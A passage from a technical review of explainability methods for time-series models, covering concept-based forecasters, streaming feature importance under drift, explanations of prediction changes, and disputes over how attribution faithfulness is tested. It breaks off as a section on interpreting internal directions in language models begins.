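The best conventional model, XGBoost, had an error of 12.34. ConceptTS comes within 3% of that only when it relies heavily on the bypass. Its error is 24% higher than XGBoost's when it relies almost entirely on its concepts. Adding concepts reduced the error, so a larger vocabulary might narrow the gap. But in this model, the bypass recovered accuracy by making the concepts explain less of the forecast. De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak around concepts in this way, and say that controlling this leakage is an open problem for time series.

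Jiang and colleagues found a similar leak in ProtoTS, which forecasts by combining typical curves according to their similarity to the input. On their data, the similarity scores were nearly the same for every input, and most of the useful information went through a separate multiplier.

The errors in the table also come from an unusually easy task. Every model received the actual future weather and levels of other pollutants, including PM10, which includes the PM2.5 particles. With past data alone, ConceptTS had an error of 55.59, and the best rival's error was less than 1 microgram lower. Neither version propagates concepts, because ConceptTS computes its concepts about the future from the future measurements it receives, so it doesn't test the second alignment condition.

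Jiang and colleagues tested whether the forecast depends on the concepts, using a version without the bypass. Inverting all the concept labels raised its error from 15.37 to 99.66, and random labels raised it to 60.82, so the decoder clearly uses the concepts. But replacing the model's estimates with the correct yes-or-no labels also raised the error, to 23.33. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the estimates express degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold". If so, an expert who corrects a concept to a plain yes or no could make the forecast worse, which weakens the case for letting people intervene on concepts. These tests replaced every concept at once, but when the researchers changed only the one for calm air, in two test cases, the predicted pollution rose as the air became calmer, as it should.

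## Explanations that are updated along with the model

A forecaster built on fixed concepts needs correcting when the machine it monitors changes. This problem is constant for a model that learns online, because the model adjusts its weights after every observation and so has no final version to explain. Some researchers therefore express the explanation as a set of scores that the system also updates with each observation.

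### How drift moves a score

Real drift changes P(Y|X), the relation between inputs X and outcomes Y, while virtual drift changes only P(X), the distribution of inputs. Either kind can affect all cases or only one group, and drift confined to one group is harder to detect.

Suppose a linear credit model scores an applicant's income as w·(x − m), where m is the average income of recent applicants. With w = 2, x = 5 and m = 3, the attribution is 4. If richer people start to apply and m rises to 4, the attribution falls to 2. If income instead becomes a weaker sign of repayment and the model learns w = 1, the attribution also falls to 2.

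Virtual drift can also change the weights, because an online model learns from whatever cases it receives. Haug and colleagues trained a logistic regression on an artificial stream with two features, and both kinds of drift changed its decision boundary and average attributions.

Feature-importance scores based on the model's error can change even when the model doesn't. For example, a frozen model might always predict the value of a feature that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. If the model is always right, shuffling the feature raises the average error from 0 to 0.5, so the feature's importance is 0.5. If the relation between the feature and the label then reverses, every prediction is wrong. Shuffling now lowers the error from 1 to 0.5, and the importance becomes −0.5.

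### Permutation importance on a stream

Ordinary permutation importance shuffles one column of a fixed dataset and measures how much the error rises. A stream has no complete column to shuffle. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, draw replacement values from past observations instead. For each new observation x_t with outcome y_t, and each feature, the method works like this:

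1. Record the current model's error on x_t.
2. Replace the feature with its value from an earlier observation, drawn at random from a small store, and record the error again.
3. Subtract the first error from the second to get λ_t.
4. Update the running importance: φ_t = (1 − α)·φ_{t−1} + α·λ_t.
5. Refresh the store with the new observation, and let the model learn from it.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a price rise that does happen, but only 0.4 after the swap. The errors are 0.1 and 0.6, so λ_t is 0.5. With α = 0.01, a running importance of 0.2 becomes 0.203.

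Step 4 is the scalar model again, with a = 1 − α and b = α. At α = 0.01, the measurements behind the estimate are on average about 100 observations old. A larger α reacts faster but averages out less noise. The table assumes independent measurements and a sudden change in the true importance:

| α | Noise, relative to one measurement | Observations to cover half the change | Observations to cover 90% |
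|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23% | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2% | 693 | 2,302 |

Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable in their experiments. A stream with one reading per second produces 230 observations in about four minutes, while an hourly stream takes almost ten days.

Fumagalli and colleagues also prove bounds on the estimate's error. For a fixed model, the bias from the starting value fades exponentially. If the model changes, the bound also grows with how much the current model differs from its earlier versions. The guarantee is therefore weakest just after a drift, when the running importance still mixes measurements of the old and new models.

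### Switching the important features mid-stream

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method under drift by training an adaptive random forest, an online ensemble of decision trees, on artificial streams of 20,000 observations. Halfway through one stream, they changed the rule that set the outcomes from one based on salary and age to one based on education and age. In another, they swapped the values of the two important features, education and age, with those of two unimportant ones, car and salary.

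Fumagalli and colleagues compared iPFI with ordinary permutation importance recomputed at fixed intervals, using the same number of model evaluations. In both streams, iPFI detected the shift and stayed close to the interval results, without the gaps between recalculations. They describe the detection as instant, but even at α = 0.01 the estimate needs 230 observations to cover 90% of a sudden change, a delay that is hardly visible on a plot of 20,000 observations. Because the interval scores also served as the "ground truth", the comparison shows only that iPFI gives similar answers sooner, not that it is more accurate.

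The scores also depend on how the method draws its replacement values. Uniform sampling is equally likely to pick any past observation. If a feature's values change at observation 10,000, 91% of the replacements drawn 1,000 observations later still come from before the change. The model then receives combinations that no longer occur, and the scores become unreliable. Fumagalli and colleagues saw this on electricity price data when they swapped the most important feature with a random one. Geometric sampling, in which each new observation overwrites a random one in the store, continued to match the interval results.

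### iSAGE and two ways to remove a feature

*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) gives each feature a share of the model's total advantage over always guessing its average prediction, whereas permutation scores don't add up to any particular total. The shares are Shapley values, computed on the model's error rather than on a single prediction.

At each observation, the algorithm puts the features in a new random order and reveals them one at a time. Suppose the error is 0.5 with no features known, 0.3 once the salary is known and 0.1 once the age is known too. Salary and age then score 0.2 each, which together account for the whole improvement of 0.4. Exponential smoothing averages the scores across observations, as in iPFI.

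While a feature is still hidden, the algorithm has to fill in a value for it. The interventional approach draws the value from recent observations, ignoring the known features. The observational approach draws it from observations that resemble the current one. To use the observational approach on a stream, Muschalik and colleagues train a small decision tree for each feature to predict it from the others, and they store recent values at the tree's leaves.

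The two approaches gave different answers on an artificial stream in which applicants earning more than 75,000 receive no commission. The interventional version sometimes pairs a high salary with a large commission, which never happens in the data, and it gave commission a clear share of the importance. The observational version gave commission almost none, because salary already carried the information relevant to the prediction. The interventional result is more useful for auditing which inputs the model responds to, as it revealed that the model had come to use commission. The observational result is better for measuring what information each feature adds, but it can change even if the model doesn't, when the relation between salary and commission shifts.

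To check iSAGE against known answers, Muschalik and colleagues joined several streams together, each with its own frozen model and SAGE values computed in advance. They compared iSAGE with SAGE recomputed over a sliding window. The table shows the mean squared error for a window of 1,000 observations:

| Method | Frequent drift | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSAGE | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
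| Sliding window, same cost | 0.462 | 0.399 | 0.080 |
| Sliding window, 20 times the cost | 0.420 | 0.320 | 0.078 |

The sliding window does badly because it applies the newest model to old observations that follow a different rule. iSAGE measures each observation once, with the model in use at the time. But the test switched models at the moment the data changed. A real online model takes time to adapt, and its errors during that time would also affect the iSAGE scores.

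Running importance scores can reveal changes in a model that its accuracy does not show. In the electricity data, one price feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 observations. Both iPFI and iSAGE show the model starting to rely on this feature when the values appear. In simulated water-pressure data, iSAGE divided an autoencoder's reconstruction error among the sensors, which made a faulty sensor easy to identify. *Explaining Change in Models and Data with Global Feature Importance and Effects* (2024) extends the incremental approach to partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction varies with one feature.

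### Knowing when an attribution is out of date

iPFI and iSAGE describe a model's behaviour over many cases. A bank that has explained thousands of individual decisions has a different problem, because it can't recompute every attribution after every update. CDLEEDS, the method of Haug and colleagues, finds the ones that need it. Because the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline, the method only has to track that difference, and it can detect outdated attributions without computing any.

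To avoid reacting to noise, the method groups similar cases and stores up to 200 recent differences for each group. It then uses a t-test to compare the older half with the newer half. Haug and colleagues tested the method on 100 cases from each of four data streams. It cut the number of recalculations by 56% on electricity data and by 96% on bank marketing data. The attributions it kept differed from recalculated ones by 0.10 to 0.45 on average, while the largest attributions were around 20.

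However, scores can change while their sum stays the same. If a model's output switches from x₁ to x₂, a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1 gets the same prediction as before, but all the credit moves from the first feature to the second. The test would miss this change in a group of such cases. It also can't identify the cause of a change it detects, because the difference depends on the model, the baseline and the mix of cases in the group.

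### Explaining the drift itself

*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) explains drift without using the deployed model. Once a detector has found when the drift occurred, the method labels each observation "before" or "after" and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. Where nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than predict each label's overall share of the data. If half the data come from each period and the classifier gives a case a 90% chance of coming from the "after" period, such cases have become about nine times as common.

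The analyst then explains this classifier with any standard method. Permutation importance shows which features separate old data from new, and a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the classifier to label an old case as new. A variant predicts the time of each observation, so it needs no single change point and suits gradual drift better.

A classifier trained only on the inputs can detect virtual drift, but it also needs the outcomes to detect real drift. If applicants with a certain income are as common as before but now default more often, the change appears only in the combination of income and default. A classifier that learns poorly may miss a change, and even a good one can't show how a bank's credit model responded to it.

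### Why did the predicted risk change?

A doctor watching a patient's risk score rise from 10% to 40% needs a different explanation from one watching it fall from 70% to 40%, even though the current prediction is the same. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) explains the change in the prediction rather than its current value. The model's weights stay fixed. The method compares the current prediction with the one the model would make without the newest measurements, filling each gap with the last known value. It then divides the difference among the new measurements using Shapley values.

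Suppose the risk would be 0.20 without any new measurements, 0.50 with only the new blood pressure, 0.15 with only the new oxygen level, and 0.40 with both. Blood pressure adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.275. Oxygen's score is −0.075, and the two scores sum to the 0.20 rise in risk. With many measurements, DeltaSHAP averages over 25 random orders and rescales the scores so that they sum to the total change in risk.

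DeltaSHAP gives no score to older readings, although their influence changes as they age. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) includes them by treating the difference between two predictions as the output of a single function, so that any attribution method can be applied. For methods such as integrated gradients with a fixed baseline, the paper shows that the change in prediction splits exactly into three parts: the effect of the newest inputs, the changed effect of inputs present in both windows, and the lost effect of the oldest inputs.

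The scalar model with a = 0.5 and b = 1 shows why this matters. It reads a window of three values, starting from 0 each time, so the readings 4, 0 and 2 give a prediction of 3. When a reading of 1 arrives, the window becomes 0, 2 and 1, and the prediction falls to 2. Relative to a baseline of zero, the new reading contributes +1, while the ageing of the 2 and the loss of the 4 contribute −1 each. DeltaSHAP would instead compare the new reading with the previous 2 and assign it the whole change of −1. Both sets of scores add up to −1, but they differ on whether the newest reading raised or lowered the prediction.

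The Delta-XAI paper also introduces SWING, a version of integrated gradients whose path runs through earlier windows of real data instead of starting from zero. Computing it for every prediction takes a lot of computation on a continuous stream. *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* (Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation for datacenter sensors. Its controller computes a new explanation when the anomaly score is unusually far from its running average, the inputs change unusually, or the last explanation is 60 steps old. Otherwise it shows the last explanation, labelled as cached context so that engineers don't mistake it for an explanation of the latest change.

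On two simulated days of temperature readings, the controller computed a new explanation at 8% of steps. In a shorter timing test, it computed one at 17% of steps, and the average time per step fell from 62.6 to 9.75 milliseconds. It produced at least one new explanation during 12 of 13 labelled anomalies. On public data from three servers, it covered every anomaly, while the same number of explanations at regular intervals covered 83%. But it can miss a change in the attributions if the score and inputs hardly change. CDLEEDS has much the same weakness.

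Rajkumar and colleagues also tested the explanations. In 50 simulated temperature cases, hiding the readings that SWING ranked highest should have reduced the change in score, but it slightly increased the change on average. Hiding the readings that four other methods ranked highest did reduce it. SWING had come first on most measures on the Delta-XAI study's hospital data. The newer test isn't enough to determine which method is better, because it used one trained model and replaced hidden readings with training averages instead of carrying the last value forward.

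### Separating the world, the model and the noise

An iPFI or iSAGE score can change because the data distribution changed, the model changed or the estimate is noisy, and the score alone doesn't separate these causes. Fixing the weights, as DeltaSHAP and SWING do, rules out a change in the model, but only between updates. Training a classifier on old and new data removes the deployed model's influence altogether. The t-test in CDLEEDS helps distinguish a change from noise, but not a change in the data distribution from a change in the model. Running iPFI several times in parallel measures the noise from the random replacements, though not the noise from which observations happened to arrive.

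A bank that has kept its old model and a sample of its old data can separate the first two causes by combining them. Suppose both changes in the earlier credit example happen together. The attribution for the applicant with x = 5 is then:

| | Old average income (3) | New average income (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (w = 2) | 4 | 2 |
| New model (w = 1) | 2 | 1 |

The score falls from 4 to 1. Changing the data first assigns 2 of the drop to the data and 1 to the model, and changing the model first reverses these amounts. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 to each. This part of the comparison covers only the applicant mix and the weights. To check for real drift, the bank can measure the old model's error on new cases whose outcomes are known. Repeating the calculations on several samples from each period would show how much of each difference is noise. The comparison requires storing old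 models and data, which methods for streams try to avoid.

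## Do the usual tests show that an attribution is faithful?

Updating an attribution is only worthwhile if it was faithful to begin with. Researchers usually check faithfulness in one of two ways. A removal test replaces the highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. A planted-signal test places a signal at a known position in artificial data and checks whether the scores are highest there. The two tests often disagree, so researchers now argue about the tests as much as about the attribution methods.

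### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, ran the first systematic comparison of interpretability methods for series with many variables. Each artificial series was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In the basic design, they filled the grid with random noise, then added 1 to every cell in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They made 70 datasets by varying the block and the kind of noise.

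They trained four kinds of network on these data: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention over earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network (which slides learned filters along the series) and a transformer. They then took the models that classified more than 95% of series correctly and applied ten attribution methods to them, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley sampling.

Most combinations of network and attribution method found the right time steps but gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. The choice of network affected the results more than the choice of attribution method, and random scores often did about as well. The same methods worked much better when an ordinary image network processed the whole grid as a picture, or when the series had only one variable. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods fail to distinguish time from features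 when the input has both, but they could not explain the mechanism mathematically.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Set all variables at one time step to zero, recompute the attributions, and add up how much they changed. This is the step's time relevance.
2. For each step whose time relevance is above a threshold, set the variables to zero one at a time and add up the changes again. This gives each variable's feature relevance.
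3. Multiply the two to get the final score.

Rescaling multiplies a time step's relevance by the relevance of each variable at that step. If a step has a time relevance of 0.8 and two of its variables have feature relevances of 0.5 and 0.1, the variables score 0.40 and 0.08. With plain gradients on the convolutional network, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be 1 for a perfect method, from 0.33 to 0.40 for a block in the middle of the grid and from 0.23 to 0.34 for a block that moved. Rescaling can require up to 2,550 extra attribution maps for a single series.

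Rescaling can fail because it measures changes in the attributions rather than in the model's output. In the scalar model, the gradients are the same for every input. Setting a reading to zero doesn't change them, so rescaled gradients give every reading a score of zero.

The benchmark also gave early evidence that removal tests can be misleading. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy when removed had the lowest precision and recall.

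### When effects cancel

The usual removal test deletes the K highest-ranked cells at once and measures the change in the prediction. Jang and colleagues, who developed TIMING, pointed out that cells with opposite effects can cancel out in this test. Suppose four cells contribute +0.30, −0.30, +0.05 and +0.05 to a predicted risk of death, and the effects add up. A correct ranking puts the first two at the top, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. A bad ranking puts the last two at the top, and removing them changes the prediction by 0.10, so the test scores the bad ranking higher.

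They therefore proposed removing one cell at a time and adding up the changes along the way. Their cumulative prediction difference is

CPD(x) = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖F(x_k↑) − F(x_{k+1}↑)‖₁

where x_k↑ is the series without the k cells that have the largest absolute scores, F gives the probability of each class, and the bars add up the absolute changes across classes. In the example, the correct ranking scores 1.2 and the bad one 0.2, because every change in the risk of death also changes the probability of survival. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum with the lowest-ranked cells removed first. A good method has a high CPD and a low CPP.

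The new measure reversed some rankings on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records. The table compares integrated gradients and TIMING with ContraLSP, TimeX++ and Extrmask, three methods designed for time series. Extrmask is Enguehard's method of learning the replacement values. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removal.

| Method | Predictions kept after removing 20% of cells (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (higher is better) | CPD, 50 cells (higher is better) |
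|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 12.69 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 23.37 | 0.204 |
| TimeX++ | 0.987 | −0.94 | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.974 | 0.12 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.44 | 0.366 |

ContraLSP changed the most predictions of the 14 methods tested but had the lowest CPD. TimeX++ did poorly on both CPD and the older measures, so it does not show the same reversal.

Comparing two rankings of the same integrated gradients scores isolates the effect of cancellation. When Jang and colleagues ranked cells by absolute score and removed the top 10%, the model kept 97.4% of its predictions. When they ranked by signed score, so that cells supporting the prediction were removed first, it kept only 85.5%, a larger drop than any specialised method produced in that comparison. CPD, however, fell from 0.342 to 0.248 with the signed ranking. A method therefore scores better under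 simultaneous removal if it leaves out evidence against the prediction. The CPP results fit this, because removing the cells that Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked lowest could still change predictions considerably.

CPD also has a weakness. It adds up all the prediction's movement, including movement back and forth, so the order in which contributions are removed can change the score. Suppose a model applies the logistic function to a sum of four contributions, two of +4 and two of −4, so its probability starts at 0.5. Removing both positive contributions and then both negative ones moves the probability by a total of 1.0. Alternating between positive and negative ones moves it by 1.93, because the probability keeps returning to 0.5, where it is most sensitive. For this reason, Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs to choose the order.

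The replacement value matters too. With training averages instead of zeros, the CPD of integrated gradients fell to 0.172 and that of TIMING to 0.177, a gap well within the standard error of 0.011. Both methods compute their scores by shrinking readings towards zero, so a test that inserts zeros suits them. Their lead over ContraLSP was large with either replacement.

Other studies still remove inputs all at once. For forecasting models, Li and colleagues replace the top-ranked past steps together with the dataset average, so opposing effects can still cancel. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two common tests that handle negative scores differently. One ranks cells by absolute score, while the other leaves out cells without a positive score. The tests also insert different replacement values, so they could give different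 results for an attribution even if all its scores were positive.

### Tests that favour opposite classes

A removal test can also work better for one class than for another. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this on four standard datasets using the degradation score:

DS = (1/m)·Σ_i (P_least,i − P_most,i)

Here P_most,i is the probability of the class after removing the i most relevant readings, and P_least,i is the probability after removing the i least relevant. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

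They suspect that classifiers learn to associate the replacement value with a class. For example, if a reading of zero usually means that a machine is working normally, replacing the most important readings of a normal series with zeros could make the model more confident, even if the attribution is correct. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the overall score when scores differ between classes. If the average score were 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the penalty would lower the overall score from 0.5 to 0. A large penalty shows that results differ between classes, but not whether the attribution or the test is responsible.

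In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted signals in artificial series of 150 steps. Both classes contained the same kind of signal, such as a pulse or a sine wave, but it was stronger or longer in class 1. The attributions located the signal better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets, yet the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. For individual series, the correlation between the two measures averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

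In one case, feature occlusion (replacing readings and recording the change in output) located a strong sine wave much better than a weak one, with scores of 0.68 and 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The degradation scores from the removal test had the opposite order, with 0.23 for the strong wave and 0.56 for the weak one. A researcher who had only the removal test, as is the case with most real data, would have wrongly concluded that the method located the weak wave better.

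It is unclear which measure to trust. For signals that shift the level of the series, the attributions tended to concentrate on the points where the level changed, while the planted-signal test treated the whole shifted stretch as the correct answer. A model may rely only on the points of change, and the test would then penalise a faithful attribution.

### Where the signal is and what the model used

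Planted signals show where the useful information is, but a model doesn't have to use all of it. In Ismail and colleagues' larger blocks, at least 875 cells carried the signal. If the noise is independent with a variance of 1, averaging nine of these cells identifies the class 99.9% of the time. A faithful attribution for a network that relied on only those nine would miss about 99% of the planted cells. Ismail and colleagues recognised that a model might not need every informative cell and also measured the loss of accuracy after masking, but they still calculated precision and recall against the planted block.

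A model can also use information outside the planted area. Baer (2026) defends planted-signal tests as a sanity check in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for such tests. If the planted signal is the only difference between the classes, an accurate model probably uses it. But as Baer points out, generating the data may accidentally create other differences that the model can use.

Standardising the data can be enough to do this. Baer and colleagues standardised their series before training. Suppose they used each series' own mean and standard deviation, and a level shift of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1 covers 60 of the 150 steps. The remaining steps average 0 in both classes before standardisation, but −0.36 in class 0 and −0.57 in class 1 afterwards. The model could then recognise the class from readings outside the planted window, and the test would count a correct attribution to those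 readings as wrong.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset, ContraLSP recovered much more of the planted signal than TIMING (0.85 against 0.43, where 1 is best) but had a lower CPD (0.158 against 0.208). ContraLSP may be better at finding the planted signal, and TIMING at finding what the network responds to. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) introduces a planted-signal benchmark for forecasting to avoid judgement calls about how to alter real inputs, but the benchmark assumes that the trained forecaster uses the planted signal.

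Measuring importance on the trained model itself is one way to avoid that assumption. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, turned silhouettes of artificial birds into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. To measure the importance of the wings, they removed them from the picture, recomputed the series and recorded how much the model's output changed. Their classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, but this doesn't undermine the test because the measured importance depends on the model's output and not on the labels.

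The best method, RISE, scored 0.52 on a similarity scale where 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.44, and KernelSHAP, which treated each of up to 1,251 steps as a separate feature, scored 0.01. RISE masks stretches of the series and observes the output, so it resembles the procedure that defines the right answer. Removing one part at a time also misses parts that can substitute for each other. If either the wings or the tail is enough for the model to recognise a bird, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero.

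### The argument from autocorrelated inputs

A more fundamental objection concerns what a faithful score should measure. Readings in a time series are usually autocorrelated, meaning each one resembles those before it. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that existing attribution methods can't handle this and proposes a stricter standard, DAG-faithfulness, named after directed acyclic graphs (diagrams of arrows that never form a loop).

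The graph for a model has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the input still tells us something about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. An attribution method produces a graph too, by drawing an arrow from each input whose score exceeds a threshold. The method is DAG-faithful if the two graphs imply the same dependencies. This leads to two conditions:

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that give the same outputs on all inputs the data can produce must get the same scores.
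- Conditional separation: an input must score zero if it tells us nothing more about the forecast once the other inputs are known.

The argument uses two successive readings, x1 and x2, and a forecast of the next one. In its first scenario, x2 = δx1 + ε, where ε is random noise. Two models forecast from these readings:

f1 = βx2

f2 = βx2 + γx1

Only f2 uses x1 directly, so x1 should score zero under f1 but not under f2. Now consider a method that scores x1 by how much knowing x1 alone changes the expected forecast:

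Φ₁ = E |E[f | x1] − E[f]|

Since x1 helps to predict x2, it gets a nonzero score under f1 too. If M is the average distance of x1 from its mean, the score is |βδ|·M under f1 and |βδ + γ|·M under f2. With β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, both scores are 0.5M, so no threshold can separate f2, which uses x1, from f1, which doesn't.

The second scenario removes the noise, so that x2 = δx1 exactly, and compares f1 with a third model:

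f3 = βx2 + γ(x2 − δx1)

The bracket is zero for every input the data can produce, so f3 always gives the same forecast as f1. But gradient methods ask what would happen if x1 changed while x2 stayed the same:

∂f3/∂x1 = −γδ

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the gradient is −0.25, so x1 gets a score under f3 but not under f1. Choosing a better path for integrated gradients wouldn't avoid this, because every point on the straight line from zero to (x1, x2) satisfies x2 = δx1 and so already stays within the data. The problem is that the derivative at each point measures the effect of changing x1 alone. If both readings change together, as they do in the data, the forecasts of f1 and f3 change by the same amount, βδ for each unit of x1.

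The paper tested eleven methods on the three models. Among them are TS-MULE and ShapTime, two perturbation methods for time series, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The table shows the score each method gave x1, with the paper's verdict where it judged the score wrong:

| Method | f1 (should be zero) | f2 (should be above zero) | f3 (should be zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
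| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20, wrong |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11, wrong |
| ShapTime | 1.27, wrong | 1.60 | 1.80, wrong |
| TS-MULE | 0.01, wrong | 0.40 | 0.20, wrong |
| Plain gradients, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25, wrong |
| Integrated gradients and a temporal version | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20, wrong |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00, wrong | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

### Does the argument hold?

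KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods correctly separated f1 from f2, so the results don't support the claim that ordinary autocorrelation makes these methods fail. The proof applies to scores based on the information x1 contains about x2. But KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP replace x1 with other values while leaving x2 alone, which doesn't change f1's output.

Some of the verdicts also depend on the choice of threshold. Dynamask is the only method with no errors because its score of 0.01 for f2 counts as correct, while the same score counts as an error for TS-MULE under f1. A threshold of 0.02 would reverse both verdicts. FIT and WinIT do no better than a method that always answers zero, which would also be right for f1 and f3.

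The case against gradients therefore rests on f3, where x2 = δx1 exactly. But x1 and x2 then determine each other, so x2 adds no information about the forecast once x1 is known. By the paper's definition, the graph should have no arrow from x2 either, although the paper's diagram includes one. A method that met the conditional separation condition would have to report that neither reading matters to f1, even though f1 is just βx2. The verdict on f3 also depends on the absence of noise. With any noise in x2, x1 affects f3 even when x2 is known, and the gradient methods are right to give x1 a score.

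On-manifold evaluation has a drawback too. If γ = −β, f3 becomes βδx1, which doesn't use x2. The condition requires f3 to get the same scores as f1, which doesn't use x1. The two models give the same outputs while the data follow their usual pattern, but if the sensor for x2 fails, only f1 gives wrong outputs.

Drift can have a similar effect. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, x1 = 10 comes with x2 = 5, and both f1 and f3 forecast 5. If δ then changes to 0.8, x2 becomes 8, and f1 forecasts 8 while f3 forecasts 8 + 0.5·(8 − 5) = 9.5. The gradients of f3 from before the drift (−0.25 for x1 and 1.5 for x2) give exactly 9.5. An explanation that met the on-manifold condition could not have shown that the models would diverge. The paper leaves the effect of such shifts open.

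Gradients worked here because f3 is linear, so its gradients are the same everywhere. This doesn't show that they are generally reliable under drift. In a neural network, a gradient measured near the old data may be of little use for understanding how the model responds to inputs further away. Sensitivity to impossible inputs may also be a distraction for someone who only wants to understand forecasts under current conditions.

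### True to the model or true to the data

The same disagreement arose earlier over Shapley values. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches that iSAGE later adapted to data streams and argued that the right choice depends on the use. The interventional approach ignores correlations between features, while the observational approach accounts for them. In a model of mortality that didn't use body mass index, the observational approach still gave that feature some importance because it was correlated with features the model did use.

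On the exact data, with x1 = 2, x2 = 1 and both averages at zero, the observational approach gives each reading a score of 0.5 under both f1 and f3. The interventional approach gives x1 and x2 scores of 0 and 1 under f1, and −0.5 and 1.5 under f3. The observational scores meet the on-manifold condition but credit x1 under f1, which does not use it. The interventional scores show which inputs each model uses, but they differ between models that behave identically on the data.

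Chen and colleagues illustrated the choice with two applications. In a loan model, changing the features that the interventional scores ranked highest reduced applicants' predicted risk of default much more than changing those that the observational scores ranked highest. This was expected because the test set features to their averages, and for a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change this causes. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a drug response, the observational scores found more of the right genes, but the aim there was to learn about biology rather than the model. Chen and colleagues think it is better for most explanations to be true to the model, since most aim to explain the model itself.

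### Models with a known mechanism

Models with mechanisms designed by researchers would provide a better test, because the researchers know what the model uses. The DAG-faithfulness paper suggests testing explanations on linear forecasting models with known coefficients and counting the arrows each explanation gets wrong. *WOMBAT* (2026) already uses models with known mechanisms, though for molecules rather than time series. In one set of seven tests, gradient methods reached an average precision of 0.93 to 1.00, while two popular methods for graph networks did no better than the baseline. The planted-signal and removal tests have rarely separated methods so clearly.

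However, knowing the mechanism doesn't settle every dispute. Every coefficient of f1 and f3 is known, but the disagreement is about whether behaviour on impossible inputs should count. In the gated scalar model, MambaLRP and MambaLIFT assigned scores of opposite sign to the same input, although every step of the calculation was visible.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are inevitable, because "faithful" doesn't specify which changes to the input to consider, what response would support the explanation, or how to combine the results. They prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

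Two of the three usual tests are comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the prediction is lost when the chosen inputs are removed, and sufficiency, which measures how much is lost when the model sees only those inputs. For example, if a model computes 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.3·x3 and all three inputs are 1, the output is 0.9. If an explanation names only x1, keeping x1 alone loses 0.3 of the output, and removing it (setting it to 0) loses nothing because x2 keeps the maximum at 1. If an explanation names only x3, keeping x3 alone loses 0.6 and removing it loses 0.3. The x1 explanation scores better on sufficiency because keeping x1 loses less, and the x3 explanation scores better on comprehensiveness because removing x3 loses more, although both tests describe the model correctly.

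The choice of criterion can decide an evaluation's result in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that some evaluations test for completeness, which integrated gradients has by design and TIMING lacks.

A fair test would therefore need a stated purpose for the explanation before any methods are compared. An engineer worried about failing sensors, for example, needs to know how the forecast changes when only one reading is wrong. The test could apply that fault to a model with known coefficients and check which attribution predicted the result. For drift, it could change δ after computing the attributions and check whether they still account for the forecasts. Repeating both tests with different amounts of noise in x2 would show how much the results depend on the readings determining each other exactly. If a method fails on these small models, where the right answer is known,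 there is little reason to trust it on a large network, although passing would not guarantee that it works there.

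## Does an internal direction keep its meaning through a conversation?

Researchers can check attribution methods on small models with known coefficients, but nobody knows the correct reading for a direction inside a language model. Researchers usually label a direction using short prompts and then apply it to much longer texts. A company that monitors a chatbot with a factuality probe therefore assumes that a high reading means the same thing at token 10,000 as at token 10. The main evidence against this assumption is a reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3, though researchers disagree about how to interpret the finding.

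### The factuality experiments

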